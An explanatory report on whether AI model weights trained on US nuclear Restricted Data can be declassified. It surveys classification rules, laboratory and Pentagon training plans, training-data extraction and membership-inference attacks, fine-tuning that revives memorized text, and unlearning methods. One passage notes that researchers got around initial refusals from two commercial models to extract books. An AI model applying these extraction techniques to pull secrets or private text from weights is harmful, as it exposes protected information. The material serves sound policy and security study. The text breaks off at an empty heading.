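# Can AI model weights trained on nuclear weapons data be declassified?

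## What nuclear Restricted Data is and how it enters a model's weights

Restricted Data (RD) is the United States legal category for information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of the material that fuels them. The Department of Energy administers RD, and three of its laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, create and hold much of it. These laboratories have begun to train AI models on their own data, and an official of the agency that oversees them has said the agency will also need to train models on classified data.

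Training produces a file of weights, the numbers that determine what a neural network can do. If RD went into the training, the file presumably has to stay on classified systems, where only people with clearances can use it. There is no known public case of the government certifying such weights as free of RD and releasing them. Broadly, the government could keep the weights classified for good, erase the classified knowledge from them, retrain a model without the classified data, or train from the start under a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the weights.

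### Restricted Data and other secrets

*Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), title 10, part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations, contains the rules officials use to carry out the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It defines Restricted Data (RD) as all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or using that material to generate energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category under section 142 of the Act. Read literally, it would cover much of civilian reactor engineering, so officials start by presuming that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are RD, even for weapons long retired, and that basic physics, chemistry and general descriptions of production processes are unclassified.

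Most other government secrets are National Security Information, which is classified under a presidential order, currently Executive Order 13526. This information becomes classified when an official determines that it needs protection and marks it. New information that fits the definition of RD, by contrast, counts as classified until the Energy Department's Director of Classification makes a determination. A classification guide, the approved list of which specific facts are classified and at what level, also sets how long National Security Information stays classified, and a date or an event can trigger automatic declassification. The regulation prohibits automatic declassification of anything that contains RD. A model trained on RD would therefore stay classified until someone with authority decided to declassify it, while one trained on old diplomatic cables could in principle be declassified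 automatically.

The same prohibition covers Formerly Restricted Data (FRD), which is still classified despite its name. FRD is information, mainly about the military use of nuclear weapons, that the Energy and Defense Departments have jointly removed from the RD category so that the armed forces can handle it much like other classified information.

### Information, matter and two kinds of declassification

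The rules distinguish information from matter. Information means facts, data or knowledge, as opposed to the medium that carries them. Matter includes physical documents, electronic instances of data, and any other representation of information, regardless of physical form. The definitions do not mention neural networks, but a file of weights is an electronic instance of data, so it fairly plainly counts as matter. It is classified matter if it "contains or reveals" classified information.

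In section 1045.30, declassification can therefore mean determining that information no longer warrants protection, or that matter no longer contains or reveals classified information. Suppose a classification guide lists as Secret RD the fact that the casing of a fictional device, the Heron, has seven coats of lacquer. In the first sense, the Energy Department decides that the number of coats no longer needs protection, which frees every report, slide or model containing the number from that restriction. In the second sense, the number stays Secret, but an authorized reviewer finds that a particular report no longer contains or reveals it, perhaps after someone has cut a paragraph.

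Most of the questions about weights arise under the second meaning. Declassifying the facts would also free the model from classification, but a laboratory that wants to release a model seldom wants to release weapon designs with it. So the facts stay classified, and the dispute is over whether the weights still contain them. A reviewer can't read weights as they would a report, and it is not obvious what it would mean for several billion numbers to "contain" the number of coats on the Heron. "Reveals" is easier to apply, because people can question the model. But a model that fails to produce the number today may produce it later if someone words the question differently or trains the model a little further.

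### How training puts a fact into the weights

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Suppose the training data includes the sentence about the Heron's casing. The training program feeds in the words up to "carries" and checks what probability the model gives to the true next word, "seven". At first this might be one in a thousand. The program then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have raised that probability, adjusts the weights slightly in that direction, and moves on to the next passage. After enough repetitions, the model gives "seven" a high probability, and the fact is in the model in the sense that a suitable prompt brings it out. The fact is usually spread over a great many weights, most of which also serve other predictions, so nobody can delete it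 the way they could delete a line from a document.

Training also does more than store sentences. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) distinguishes training, which reduces a model's errors on a finite dataset, from learning, which reduces its errors on the wider distribution the data came from. A model trained on many reports about devices like the Heron may therefore correctly predict facts that no report states.

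Classified data can enter a model during pretraining or fine-tuning, and the stage matters. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning trains the resulting weights further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In the broad sense, it includes continued pretraining, in which the model is still trained to predict the next token, but on a new body of raw text. A laboratory that fine-tunes a public model on classified reports still has the base model from before any classified training, and whatever the reports contributed lies in the difference between the two sets of weights. If the reports had been part of pretraining, the laboratory would have no clean base model to return to.

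A model can also use a document without being trained on it. A user pastes the text into the prompt, or a search tool fetches it, and the model uses that text to answer without any change to its weights. Until now, commercial models on classified systems have usually been used this way, which raises almost no question about declassifying their weights.

### Untraining, unlearning and the reference model

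How much did one document contribute? Triantafillou and colleagues use a measure from the machine-learning researcher Vitaly Feldman. One trains many models with the document and many without it, and compares how often each group gets the document's content right:

memorization score = Pr[correct | trained with the document] − Pr[correct | trained without it]

If 90 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second complete the Heron sentence with "seven", the score is 0.88. If forty other reports in the training data also contain the number, leaving out one report barely changes the models' answers, so its score falls to about zero even though every model can supply the number.

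This is the point on which Triantafillou and colleagues build their main argument. Researchers use "unlearning" for nearly any attempt to take something out of a trained model, and the word covers two different tasks. Untraining undoes the effect of having trained on particular examples, the forget set, while keeping performance on the rest, the retain set. The ideal result is a model that nobody could distinguish from one retrained on the retain set alone. Because random choices during training give slightly different weights on every run, the formal definition compares probabilities. For any collection R of possible weights,

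Pr[retrained weights fall in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[untrained weights fall in R] + δ

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures produce exactly the same spread of models; small values allow a small difference.

Unlearning in the strict sense goes further, treating the forget set as a sample of some body of knowledge or some behaviour. Its target is a model that never trained on any example of it, listed or not. If the forget set contains one Heron report and the retain set contains forty, the model still answers "seven" after perfect untraining but not after perfect unlearning. The two tasks coincide when the forget set includes every relevant example. A laboratory with complete records of its training data might hope to achieve this, but an overlooked memo would prevent it. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and others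 on corrupted training data, in which methods designed for a complete list of the bad examples failed catastrophically when the researchers supplied only part of the list. Listing every example of secret data poses much the same problem.

Both definitions measure success against a reference model, a comparable model trained without the data in question. For weights trained on RD, the reference shows how much a model could answer without that training, which may be quite a lot. The reference can answer some forget-set questions correctly by generalizing from other material, and a model that has unlearned the RD should then answer them correctly too. The regulation's test makes no such allowance on its face, since it depends on whether matter contains or reveals classified information, not on how the information got there. A reviewer could therefore still be concerned that a model reveals classified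 information even if it matches its reference perfectly.

Another limit, which Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge, is that their definition of unlearning works only where one can identify the training examples that carry the thing to be forgotten. That is possible for the number of coats on the Heron, but it may not be for a general skill at designing similar devices, built up from thousands of documents.

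They leave aside another distinction that matters a great deal for classified weights, between suppressing knowledge and removing it. Knowledge is suppressed if it no longer shows in a model's outputs but someone who has the weights can still recover it, and removed if it cannot be recovered. Suppose a treated model answers every question about the Heron with "I don't know", and an hour of fine-tuning on other, harmless facts about the Heron brings "seven" back. The number was suppressed, and on any natural reading the file contained it all along.

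### What the laboratories and the Pentagon have announced

Work at the three laboratories makes the question practical. In December 2025 Sandia announced Chandler, a prototype language model it had built with Los Alamos and Livermore. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile, funded the project. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* says the project used federated learning, in which each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own computers with its own data. Software then averages the weights into a single model and sends it back for the next round. The laboratories shared weights "without explicitly exchanging the datasets themselves", under a memorandum of understanding among their computing executives. The word "explicitly" matters because sharing the weights also shares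 any information they retain from the data.

In the same announcement, Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in NNSA's Office of Advanced Simulation and Computing, said that NNSA would need "an enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets". That statement is about future needs and does not describe what data went into Chandler.

Little is public about Chandler's own training data. Sandia Lab News describes unique, specialized and sensitive datasets that are "not easily shareable", but does not give their classification. Carlson (2026), *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, a set of Sandia slides from August, gives more detail on what appears to be the same project, though it does not use the name Chandler. The base models were public, mainly Meta's Llama 3 family in sizes from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. One dataset was about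 2 billion tokens of scientific preprints posted since January 2024, after the base models' cut-off date, which the team used to compare federated with ordinary training. The other was "actual data from three labs", unevenly divided, of which Sandia's initial share was about 150 million tokens. Carlson calls the Energy Department's data proprietary but does not state its classification either. The laboratories' data may therefore have been unclassified or classified, and nothing public shows that it included RD.

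According to the slides, two passes over the preprints took 45 hours for the 8-billion-parameter model on four processors, and 38 hours for the 70-billion-parameter model on 64. Training on this scale is quick enough that a laboratory could repeat a run with some of the data left out.

Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* describes models intended for "ND applications", probably nuclear deterrence. These models might shorten modernization cycles, which now last more than a decade. Sandia also plans research to ensure that the model will not memorize or replicate the shared data but will "still understand it". That goal would be sensible for privacy or copyright, but it is awkward for RD because the regulation protects facts and knowledge as well as documents. A model that understood the Heron reports without repeating a sentence of them might still contain all their secrets.

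In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported, citing a defense official, that the Pentagon was discussing a similar arrangement, in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data in secure environments. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in accredited data centers, the department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearances. Tests on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images would come first. The report's examples of classified data, surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, would ordinarily be National Security Information, so the plan is relevant to RD mainly by analogy. Aalok Mehta, a former AI policy lead at Google and OpenAI cited in Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly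 plans to train AI models*, saw little danger of the information going public but raised a concern that applies directly to RD, that a model shared across the department could reveal the information to personnel without the right clearance.

Later news from the Pentagon is more about using models than training them. In May 2026 eight companies agreed to deploy their models on its classified networks, DefenseScoop reported. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other vendors' models, but does not mention training on classified data. Fortune (2026) reported that the military version of ChatGPT, which handles sensitive but unclassified information, will not use that information to train its models.

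The infrastructure is further along on the nuclear side. On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, built with Amazon Web Services, that is the first with enterprise-wide authorization to process Secret RD. It will house NNSA's first workloads under the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Carlson reports that the federated training system is being adapted for the same program, to train large models of partial differential equations, the mathematics behind physical simulation. Such models produce numbers instead of sentences, but they may be no easier to release. Officials presume that the properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion are RD when they are useful mainly for weapon design, and a simulation model could reveal those properties by predicting them accurately. Neither NNSA nor Carlson states whether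 the training data will include RD.

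## The case that the weights must stay classified for good

The most cautious position is that weights trained on RD should never leave classified systems. Models memorize some of their training data, and anyone who holds the weights can probe them for that data with no limit on queries and no log of them. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them. RD can stay secret for decades, so a released model would also have to withstand extraction methods that nobody has invented yet. On this view, the only safe rule is that weights inherit the classification of their training data, whatever tests find today.

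*Securing Sensitive AI* (Amaya and McDonald, 2025) states that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification". It says "the default answer must be yes" to the question of whether such a model is locked down forever. Amaya and McDonald both work for ECS, a contractor that sells federal agencies help with this decision. Their paper covers sensitive government data in general, not RD specifically.

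Government rules don't clearly settle the matter. The Information Security Oversight Office sets standards for National Security Information. A notice it issued in March 2026 (ISOO 2026) bars agency staff from entering classified information into AI systems connected to the internet or to unaccredited networks, but gives no rule for weights trained on such information and does not discuss RD. The nearest rule is for documents. Under the security rules for contractors in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, someone who writes a new document from classified sources carries their markings forward and applies the longest period of classification among them. By analogy, weights made from thousands of reports would take the strictest marking among them. The analogy is imperfect because nobody knows which facts in the weights came from which source, as a writer would with a document.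 Older systems that drew inferences from defense data did not have this problem. As an article on a Canisius University blog points out, people had written their rules, so a reviewer could realistically check that the rules would produce nothing classified.

### What an attacker can learn

Verbatim memorization means that the weights encode a particular training passage, so that the model gives it an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to write the passage out. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, keep the two apart, because a model can encode a passage that it almost never produces. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

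P(passage | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

If the model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, it produces the whole passage about once in 200 tries. At 0.5 per token, still far above chance, it does so about once in a quadrillion. Someone who can only send prompts would never see that passage. Someone with the weights can calculate the probability of any passage directly, and so can detect that the model has memorized it, but must already have the passage or a good guess at it.

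The course notes in MIT's *Data Privacy and Security* define membership inference as an attack in which someone who has a record tries to learn whether it was in a model's training data. One method is to train a similar model on known records, learn how its confidence differs between records it has seen and records it hasn't, and look for the same difference in the target. Even a yes or no can be valuable. Suppose a foreign analyst has a leaked memo about the Heron and suspects it is a forgery. If a laboratory's model shows signs of having trained on the memo, the memo is probably genuine. Query access may be enough for this attack, especially if the system reports its confidence, but the weights give exact probabilities for every token.

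Model inversion uses a model's behavior to reconstruct a representation of its training data. In the standard example, an attacker knows the name of someone in a face-recognition system but not the face. The attacker starts with an arbitrary image and keeps adjusting it to raise the system's confidence in that name, until the image resembles the person. An attacker who can only query the model usually gets a kind of average of the training pictures. An attacker with the weights can calculate which changes will help, and one who also has the internal values that a picture produced in the network may recover the picture itself. A model trained to recognize devices from photographs might reveal the rough appearance of the Heron this way.

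### What the experiments have recovered

Nicholas Carlini and others showed in 2021 that language models can reproduce training text word for word. Researchers now commonly test for this by giving a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and checking whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Models memorize "portions, but not all" of their training data, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

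Those portions can be large. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts in August and September 2025 to extract thirteen books from four commercial models, using only the access of an ordinary paying customer. The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Their best runs on the first Harry Potter book recovered 95.8 percent of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They had to get around initial refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1. Most of their other runs recovered 10 percent of a book or less.

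Cooper and colleagues measured how much more text the weights hold than a user can extract. They took four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, and paired each with a book by the same author that appeared after the model's training. The later book shows how well the model can predict that author's prose without having seen it. A passage in the older book counted as memorized only if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in the later one, excluding quotations from older works. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and effectively none of *Killer Instinct*. But a user could expect to extract only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word within 100,000 tries per passage. The least probable memorized passages would take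 about 3 × 10²¹ tries to extract, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries a second.

That gap is the main worry for someone who favors permanent classification. More than half of the book is in the weights but can't be extracted by ordinary sampling, and it stays out of reach only until someone finds a better method. Cooper and colleagues mention a recent technique that extracts low-probability passages with roughly as much computation as 20 samples. Having the weights already makes extraction easier. Ahmed and colleagues note that earlier researchers reproduced nearly the whole of the same Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B with beam search, a procedure that follows several likely continuations at once. Customers of a commercial model can't run beam search, because they don't control how the model chooses its words.

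Fine-tuning can also bring back text that a model otherwise doesn't reproduce. For *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7 percent of a book on average, and never more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books, with single passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone brought back text from books by more than 30 other authors, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories brought back very little. The text must therefore have been in the weights from the original training. Llama 3.1 405B provided more direct evidence of this. The base model reproduced the books readily,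 the version trained to be a helpful assistant hardly did, and fine-tuning that version restored most of the ability. Relearning attacks on models that have been through unlearning rely on a similar effect.

The headline figure needs care because Liu and colleagues counted any match of five words or more, pooled over 100 attempts at each passage. In the tests across authors, matches of five to nine words made up 77 percent of the text recovered, and runs of 50 words or more made up under 6 percent. But control comparisons indicated that chance would produce far fewer matches, and for one book, *Coraline*, GPT-4o produced 69 percent of the text in runs of more than 50 words.

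Memorization increases with model size and with how often a passage appears in the training data, according to earlier research that Liu and colleagues cite. Stopping training early may not prevent it, because *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the memorization in Pythia-1B, a small open model, happens early in training.

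It is unclear how far this carries over to RD. The books in these experiments are mostly famous, so the training data probably contains many copies and quotations of them. A laboratory that fine-tunes on internal reports might make only one or two passes over documents that appear once each, and its model could well memorize less of them word for word. But reports from one program tend to repeat the same facts, and a secret such as the number of coats on the Heron is only one word long.

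An answer as short as "seven" might be a guess, which weakens it as evidence. When Cooper and colleagues asked another open model, OLMo 2 32B, for the next ten tokens of Wikipedia passages, about a quarter of its apparent successes on training text could have been ordinary prediction. If the laboratory started from a public model, an attacker with the released weights can check whether the answer is a guess by comparing the two models. If the public version gives "seven" a probability of one in a thousand and the released version gives it 0.9, the classified training is the likely reason.

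What happened after the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues shows why it matters whether a model can be withdrawn. They told the four companies about their results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. In that time Claude 3.7 Sonnet disappeared from Anthropic's public interface, for reasons they do not give, though the procedure still worked on some of the other systems. A company that runs a model on its own computers can at least withdraw it or add a filter, but a laboratory that had published the weights could do neither.

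### Sandia's "leaky black box" and the SAILS program

The nuclear laboratories have known about these risks for years. In February 2019, Kegelmeyer, Wendt and Safta gave a Sandia briefing titled *An Overview of Training Data Security Vulnerabilities* (2019), with the subtitle "Machine Learning is a Leaky Black Box". They presented an expanded version at Los Alamos that June. The briefing lists six vulnerabilities. Two involve malicious code that hides training data in a model. The others are accidental memorization, membership inference, "attribute inference" (which includes model inversion) and model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. In another form of attribute inference, an attacker who knows most of a training record uses the model to work out the missing value. Someone who had a Heron report with the number of coats blacked out would do something close to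 this.

The briefing concluded that one "can't block exfiltration with a black box", meaning that letting people query a model while hiding its weights is not a reliable defense. Kegelmeyer and colleagues were considering a decision tree, a simple model made of yes-or-no thresholds, with stolen data hidden in the last digits of the thresholds. In work then under way at Sandia, carefully chosen queries could reveal those digits exactly. This does not show that anyone can copy a large language model's weights by querying it.

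They called their own advice "distressingly shallow". They told laboratories to learn about differential privacy, to avoid pretrained networks they had not trained themselves, to think carefully before letting a model emit anything more than a classification, and to inspect their models ("Good luck; tools are scarce"). Current practice goes against some of this advice. The laboratories' federated project started from Meta's Llama models, and a language model emits far more than a classification. Five years later the tools had apparently not improved much. In the Sandia seminar *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Eugenio (2024) repeated that tools were scarce and warned that "just using the model can reveal private training data".

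The second slide of the Los Alamos briefing bears the name of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community. IARPA was then preparing a program on the same problem, called Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems (SAILS). The program sought ways to train models that would not reveal sensitive information, whether an attacker could only query the model or had full knowledge of it. Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* (2019) reported a plan for four six-month rounds of competition on text, face-recognition and voice models.

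It isn't clear that SAILS ever addressed models trained on sensitive government data. The draft announcement, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program*, refers to "proprietary and sensitive datasets" that give their owners a competitive advantage. Its examples involve individuals, such as recovering someone's face or finding out whether their data was used. The announcement does not mention government or classified data, though an intelligence agency may well have had its own data in mind.

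### Harmless models under the same rule

Most training data never comes out of a model, and a rule that ignores what a model contains will classify many harmless ones. In the Wikipedia experiment, OLMo 2 32B completed only 0.74 percent of the training passages when the researchers asked for 50 exact tokens. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Rabin, McGregor and Judd, 2025) tested for data closer to a secret, using email addresses, phone numbers and passwords for software services found in the computer code on which two smaller OLMo models had trained. The researchers masked these items and asked the models to fill them in from the surrounding code. The models supplied the right one in at most 0.63 percent of cases on the first try, and in 2.41 percent with ten tries.

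As an extreme case, suppose a laboratory fits a straight line to its Heron archive to predict a report's length from the year it was written. This model has two weights. Nobody could work out the number of coats from them, yet the inheritance rule would keep them classified for good.

Supporters of the rule can fairly reply that an average extraction rate is a poor guide to the worst case, which matters most with weapon designs. If someone extracted 0.63 percent of the 100,000 secrets a model was trained on, 630 would be exposed. Cooper and colleagues stress that a passage that fails their extraction test may still be in the weights, and a different prompt or method could extract it. Supporters can add that the rule is less restrictive than it seems, because cleared staff can go on using the model on classified systems, and a laboratory that wants a public model can train one on unclassified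 data.

The two-weight model is harder to answer. Supporters could exempt models that are plainly too small to hold anything secret, but they would then concede that classification depends on what the weights contain rather than the data used to train them. The rule would become a strong presumption of classification that evidence could overturn.

Amaya and McDonald take this weaker position. They would allow a model's classification to be lowered in rare cases, on four conditions. The agency must define what makes the data sensitive, show with technical evidence that the model no longer contains or reveals it, put the model through adversarial testing and a formal privacy evaluation, and keep monitoring and controlling it afterwards. The second condition closely matches the Energy Department's test for declassifying matter. The fourth is possible if the model moves to a less restricted government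 network, but nobody can monitor or control weights that anyone can download. Taken literally, these conditions would allow some models to move down a level but rule out a public release.

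## The case for erasing the knowledge from existing weights

Amaya and McDonald would lower a model's classification only after an agency showed that the sensitive data was no longer in it, which assumes that the data can be removed. Machine unlearning attempts to remove it by further training or by changing weights directly. The main argument for unlearning is that it costs less than retraining. Retraining a large model from scratch takes an enormous amount of computing, and Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) call it "often prohibitively expensive" in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. Unlearning can take a few hundred small updates. A targeted edit might also preserve nearly all of a model's usefulness, because the unwanted facts are a tiny part of what a large model has learned. A model trained on much of the internet and one archive of Heron reports is useful mostly for reasons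 unrelated to the Heron.

A laboratory could erase the knowledge from a copy and keep the original weights. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) suggests that developers offer the public an unlearned model and keep the full one for approved users, such as virologists. Similarly, cleared staff could continue using the original weights on a classified system while reviewers examined the treated copy.

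The cost argument is weaker if the model learned the RD during fine-tuning, because the laboratory still has its base model and could fine-tune it again in days. It is strongest if the RD was part of pretraining, or if the laboratory has since spent years training the classified weights further. Researchers developed erasure methods for private data, copyrighted books and published knowledge about weapons, so what follows applies to RD by analogy.

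### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

The simplest method runs training in reverse. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to make the next token less probable instead of more, for passages in the forget set only. It minimizes

L_GA = average over the forget set of log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to text y after prompt x. Any weight in the network can change, and nothing in the formula protects what the model should keep.

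The process has no natural end. The logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, so even after the probability of "seven" has dropped from 0.9 to 0.001, the formula still rewards lowering it to 0.0001. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that an example can change the weights about as much after the model has forgotten it as before. The weights keep moving, and the model soon loses its general abilities and produces gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Stopping early helps, but they found no pattern in when to stop. Most later methods add a retain loss, which means they also train the model in the ordinary way on the retain set at the same time.

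Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the formula so that the push fades:

L_NPO = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + r^β), where r = π(y | x) / π_original(y | x)

Here r is the model's current probability for a passage divided by its probability before unlearning began. As r approaches zero, so does the loss. NPO multiplies each example's gradient under gradient ascent by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). That factor is 1 at the start. With β set to 1, it is about 0.02 by the time the probability of "seven" has fallen from 0.9 to 0.009. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. NPO can still change any weight, but it changes them less. In a simplified model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

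Their main experiment resembles the case of a laboratory that has fine-tuned a public model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on TOFU, a set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each, then tried to make it forget some of them. None of the facts could have come from pretraining, and the researchers could easily train a reference model without the authors to be forgotten. They counted forgetting as meaningful if a statistical test comparing the unlearned model's behavior with the reference model's on the forgotten questions gave a p-value above 0.05. With 20 authors to forget, only NPO with a retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's general performance. With more tuning, it also passed with 180 authors to forget. But a pass means only that one test failed to tell the models apart, which is much weaker than showing that they are the same.

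### Misdirecting the activations

Li and colleagues' own method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works on activations, the values a network computes internally as it processes text. Each layer of the network passes its activations to the next. If an early layer produces nonsense whenever the text concerns a dangerous subject, the later layers have little to work with. RMU minimizes L_forget + α × L_retain, where

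L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

M(t) stands for the activations at one chosen layer when the model processes token t, before unlearning (old) or during it (new). The vector u is a random direction, fixed at the start, and c sets how far to push the activations. The forget term pushes activations on hazardous text toward a large, meaningless vector, and the retain term keeps activations on harmless text where they were. An earlier version pushed activations toward a direction meant to resemble a novice's. Li and colleagues then found that the unlearning came from the size of the activations, and that a random direction worked just as well.

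RMU changes weights only in the feed-forward blocks of three consecutive layers. Researchers believe feed-forward blocks store much of a model's factual knowledge. Because it changes so few weights, the method requires little compute, at 150 to 500 updates, but it leaves any hazardous facts stored in other layers in place. Li and colleagues concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

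A newer relative, MLP Breaking, also targets the feed-forward blocks. As Xiao and colleagues describe it, the method changes a block's output h on forget-set text until it is perpendicular to the original output h₀, by minimizing

L = average over forget-set tokens of max(0, ⟨h, h₀⟩ / ‖h₀‖²)

The loss reaches zero once the two are perpendicular, so training doesn't push them any further. It works best with a filter called collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), which Sondej and Yang introduced in 2025. Before each update, CIR removes the directions that dominate the model's representations, which mostly reflect what many texts share. The update then mainly affects what is specific to the forget set.

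### Editing and pruning located components

Other methods first try to find where the knowledge is. Selective synaptic dampening estimates how important each weight is to the model's performance on the forget set and on the retain set. If the first figure exceeds the second by more than a chosen threshold, it shrinks the weight:

new weight = old weight × λ × (importance to retain set / importance to forget set)

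The constant λ sets how much the rule shrinks the selected weights, and the rule never enlarges a weight. It leaves all the others unchanged. Pruning is blunter and removes whole neurons. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to models that handle images as well as text. Model editing, which Kevin Meng and others demonstrated on GPT models in 2022, rewrites part of one layer so that the model answers a given prompt differently. It could replace "seven" with "five", but it suits single facts better than a whole field of knowledge.

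A reviewer might like these methods because the laboratory could list exactly which weights it had changed and why. But few weights are used for only one fact, and the one method of this kind that Li and colleagues tested badly damaged the model.

### The WMDP benchmark and its first results

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to measure hazardous knowledge and to test ways of removing it. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. None is about nuclear weapons, although the White House order that Li and colleagues cite as motivation named nuclear and radiological weapons as well. (The first release, which the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* announced, had 4,157 questions.)

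The test is called a "proxy" because it is public and so could not contain the most dangerous facts. Academics and consultants instead wrote questions about precursors, neighbors and components of those facts. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question, and lawyers reviewed the set against export controls. Li and colleagues tested the proxy against 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. The model's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. A nuclear laboratory would need a proxy less, because it could write questions from its classification guides and run the test on a classified system.

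Random guessing scores 25 percent on WMDP, so good unlearning should lower a model's accuracy toward that level without changing its other scores. Li and colleagues measured general knowledge with MMLU, a test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU cut WMDP accuracy from 63.7 to 31.2 percent in biology and from 44.0 to 28.2 percent in cybersecurity, while MMLU fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent. The larger Yi-34B fell from 75.3 to 30.7 percent in biology and lost 2 points on MMLU. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they doubted the benefit would justify the damage, and Zephyr's chemistry score stayed at 45.8 percent.

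The older methods did much worse on Zephyr. Selective synaptic dampening left the biology score at 50.2 percent and still lowered the MMLU score by 17 points. LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with other losses, barely reduced the biology score, and the model's conversational fluency rating fell from 7.33 to 1.00. But both were adaptations, and selective synaptic dampening was originally designed for image classifiers.

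The biology result is weaker evidence than it might be that the method removes knowledge beyond the forget set. The forget set left out the questions but included the papers experts had used to write them. A laboratory that had overlooked a Heron memo would be relying on the method to remove facts whose source was not in the forget set.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later methods remove more knowledge with less damage to the model's general abilities. Xiao and colleagues compared several on Llama 3.1 8B, using a version of WMDP without duplicate questions. RMU lowered the biology score from 64.0 to 26.7 percent but also lowered MMLU by almost 20 points, far more than Li and colleagues had seen on other models. MLP Breaking with CIR lowered biology to 22.1 percent and cybersecurity from 57.6 to 20.2, and MMLU fell by no more than 0.3 points from its original 65.1 in either case. These are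 some of the best published figures under ordinary testing. Xiao and colleagues' own method adds a step to make the forgetting harder to reverse, and its scores under ordinary testing are about the same.

Two papers from November 2026 report unlearning methods that do less damage to a model's other knowledge than aggressive methods do. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) uses a model's unstable and unsupported answers to find where to intervene, and reports WMDP scores close to chance with a smaller loss on MMLU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) restricts changes to directions that should interfere little with retained knowledge, but still reports a clear trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping the rest.

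The lowest score isn't always the best. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), researchers read 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged 20 harmless. A model that answered those 20 correctly and guessed on the other 108 would score about 37 percent, which is what their method achieved on Gemma 2 9B, down from 58. A model that scores 25 percent on the 128 questions has probably lost harmless knowledge too. Scores below 25 percent may just be noise, but a model that reliably avoided the right answer would give a clue to what it was.

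These experiments also differ from a laboratory's problem. The knowledge in WMDP overlaps heavily with ordinary pretraining data, as *ICCU* (2026) points out, so researchers apply unlearning to public models as released. RD that entered through fine-tuning would be newer to the model and perhaps less entangled with its other knowledge, as the facts about the invented authors were. That might make the RD easier to remove.

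### Damage to neighboring knowledge

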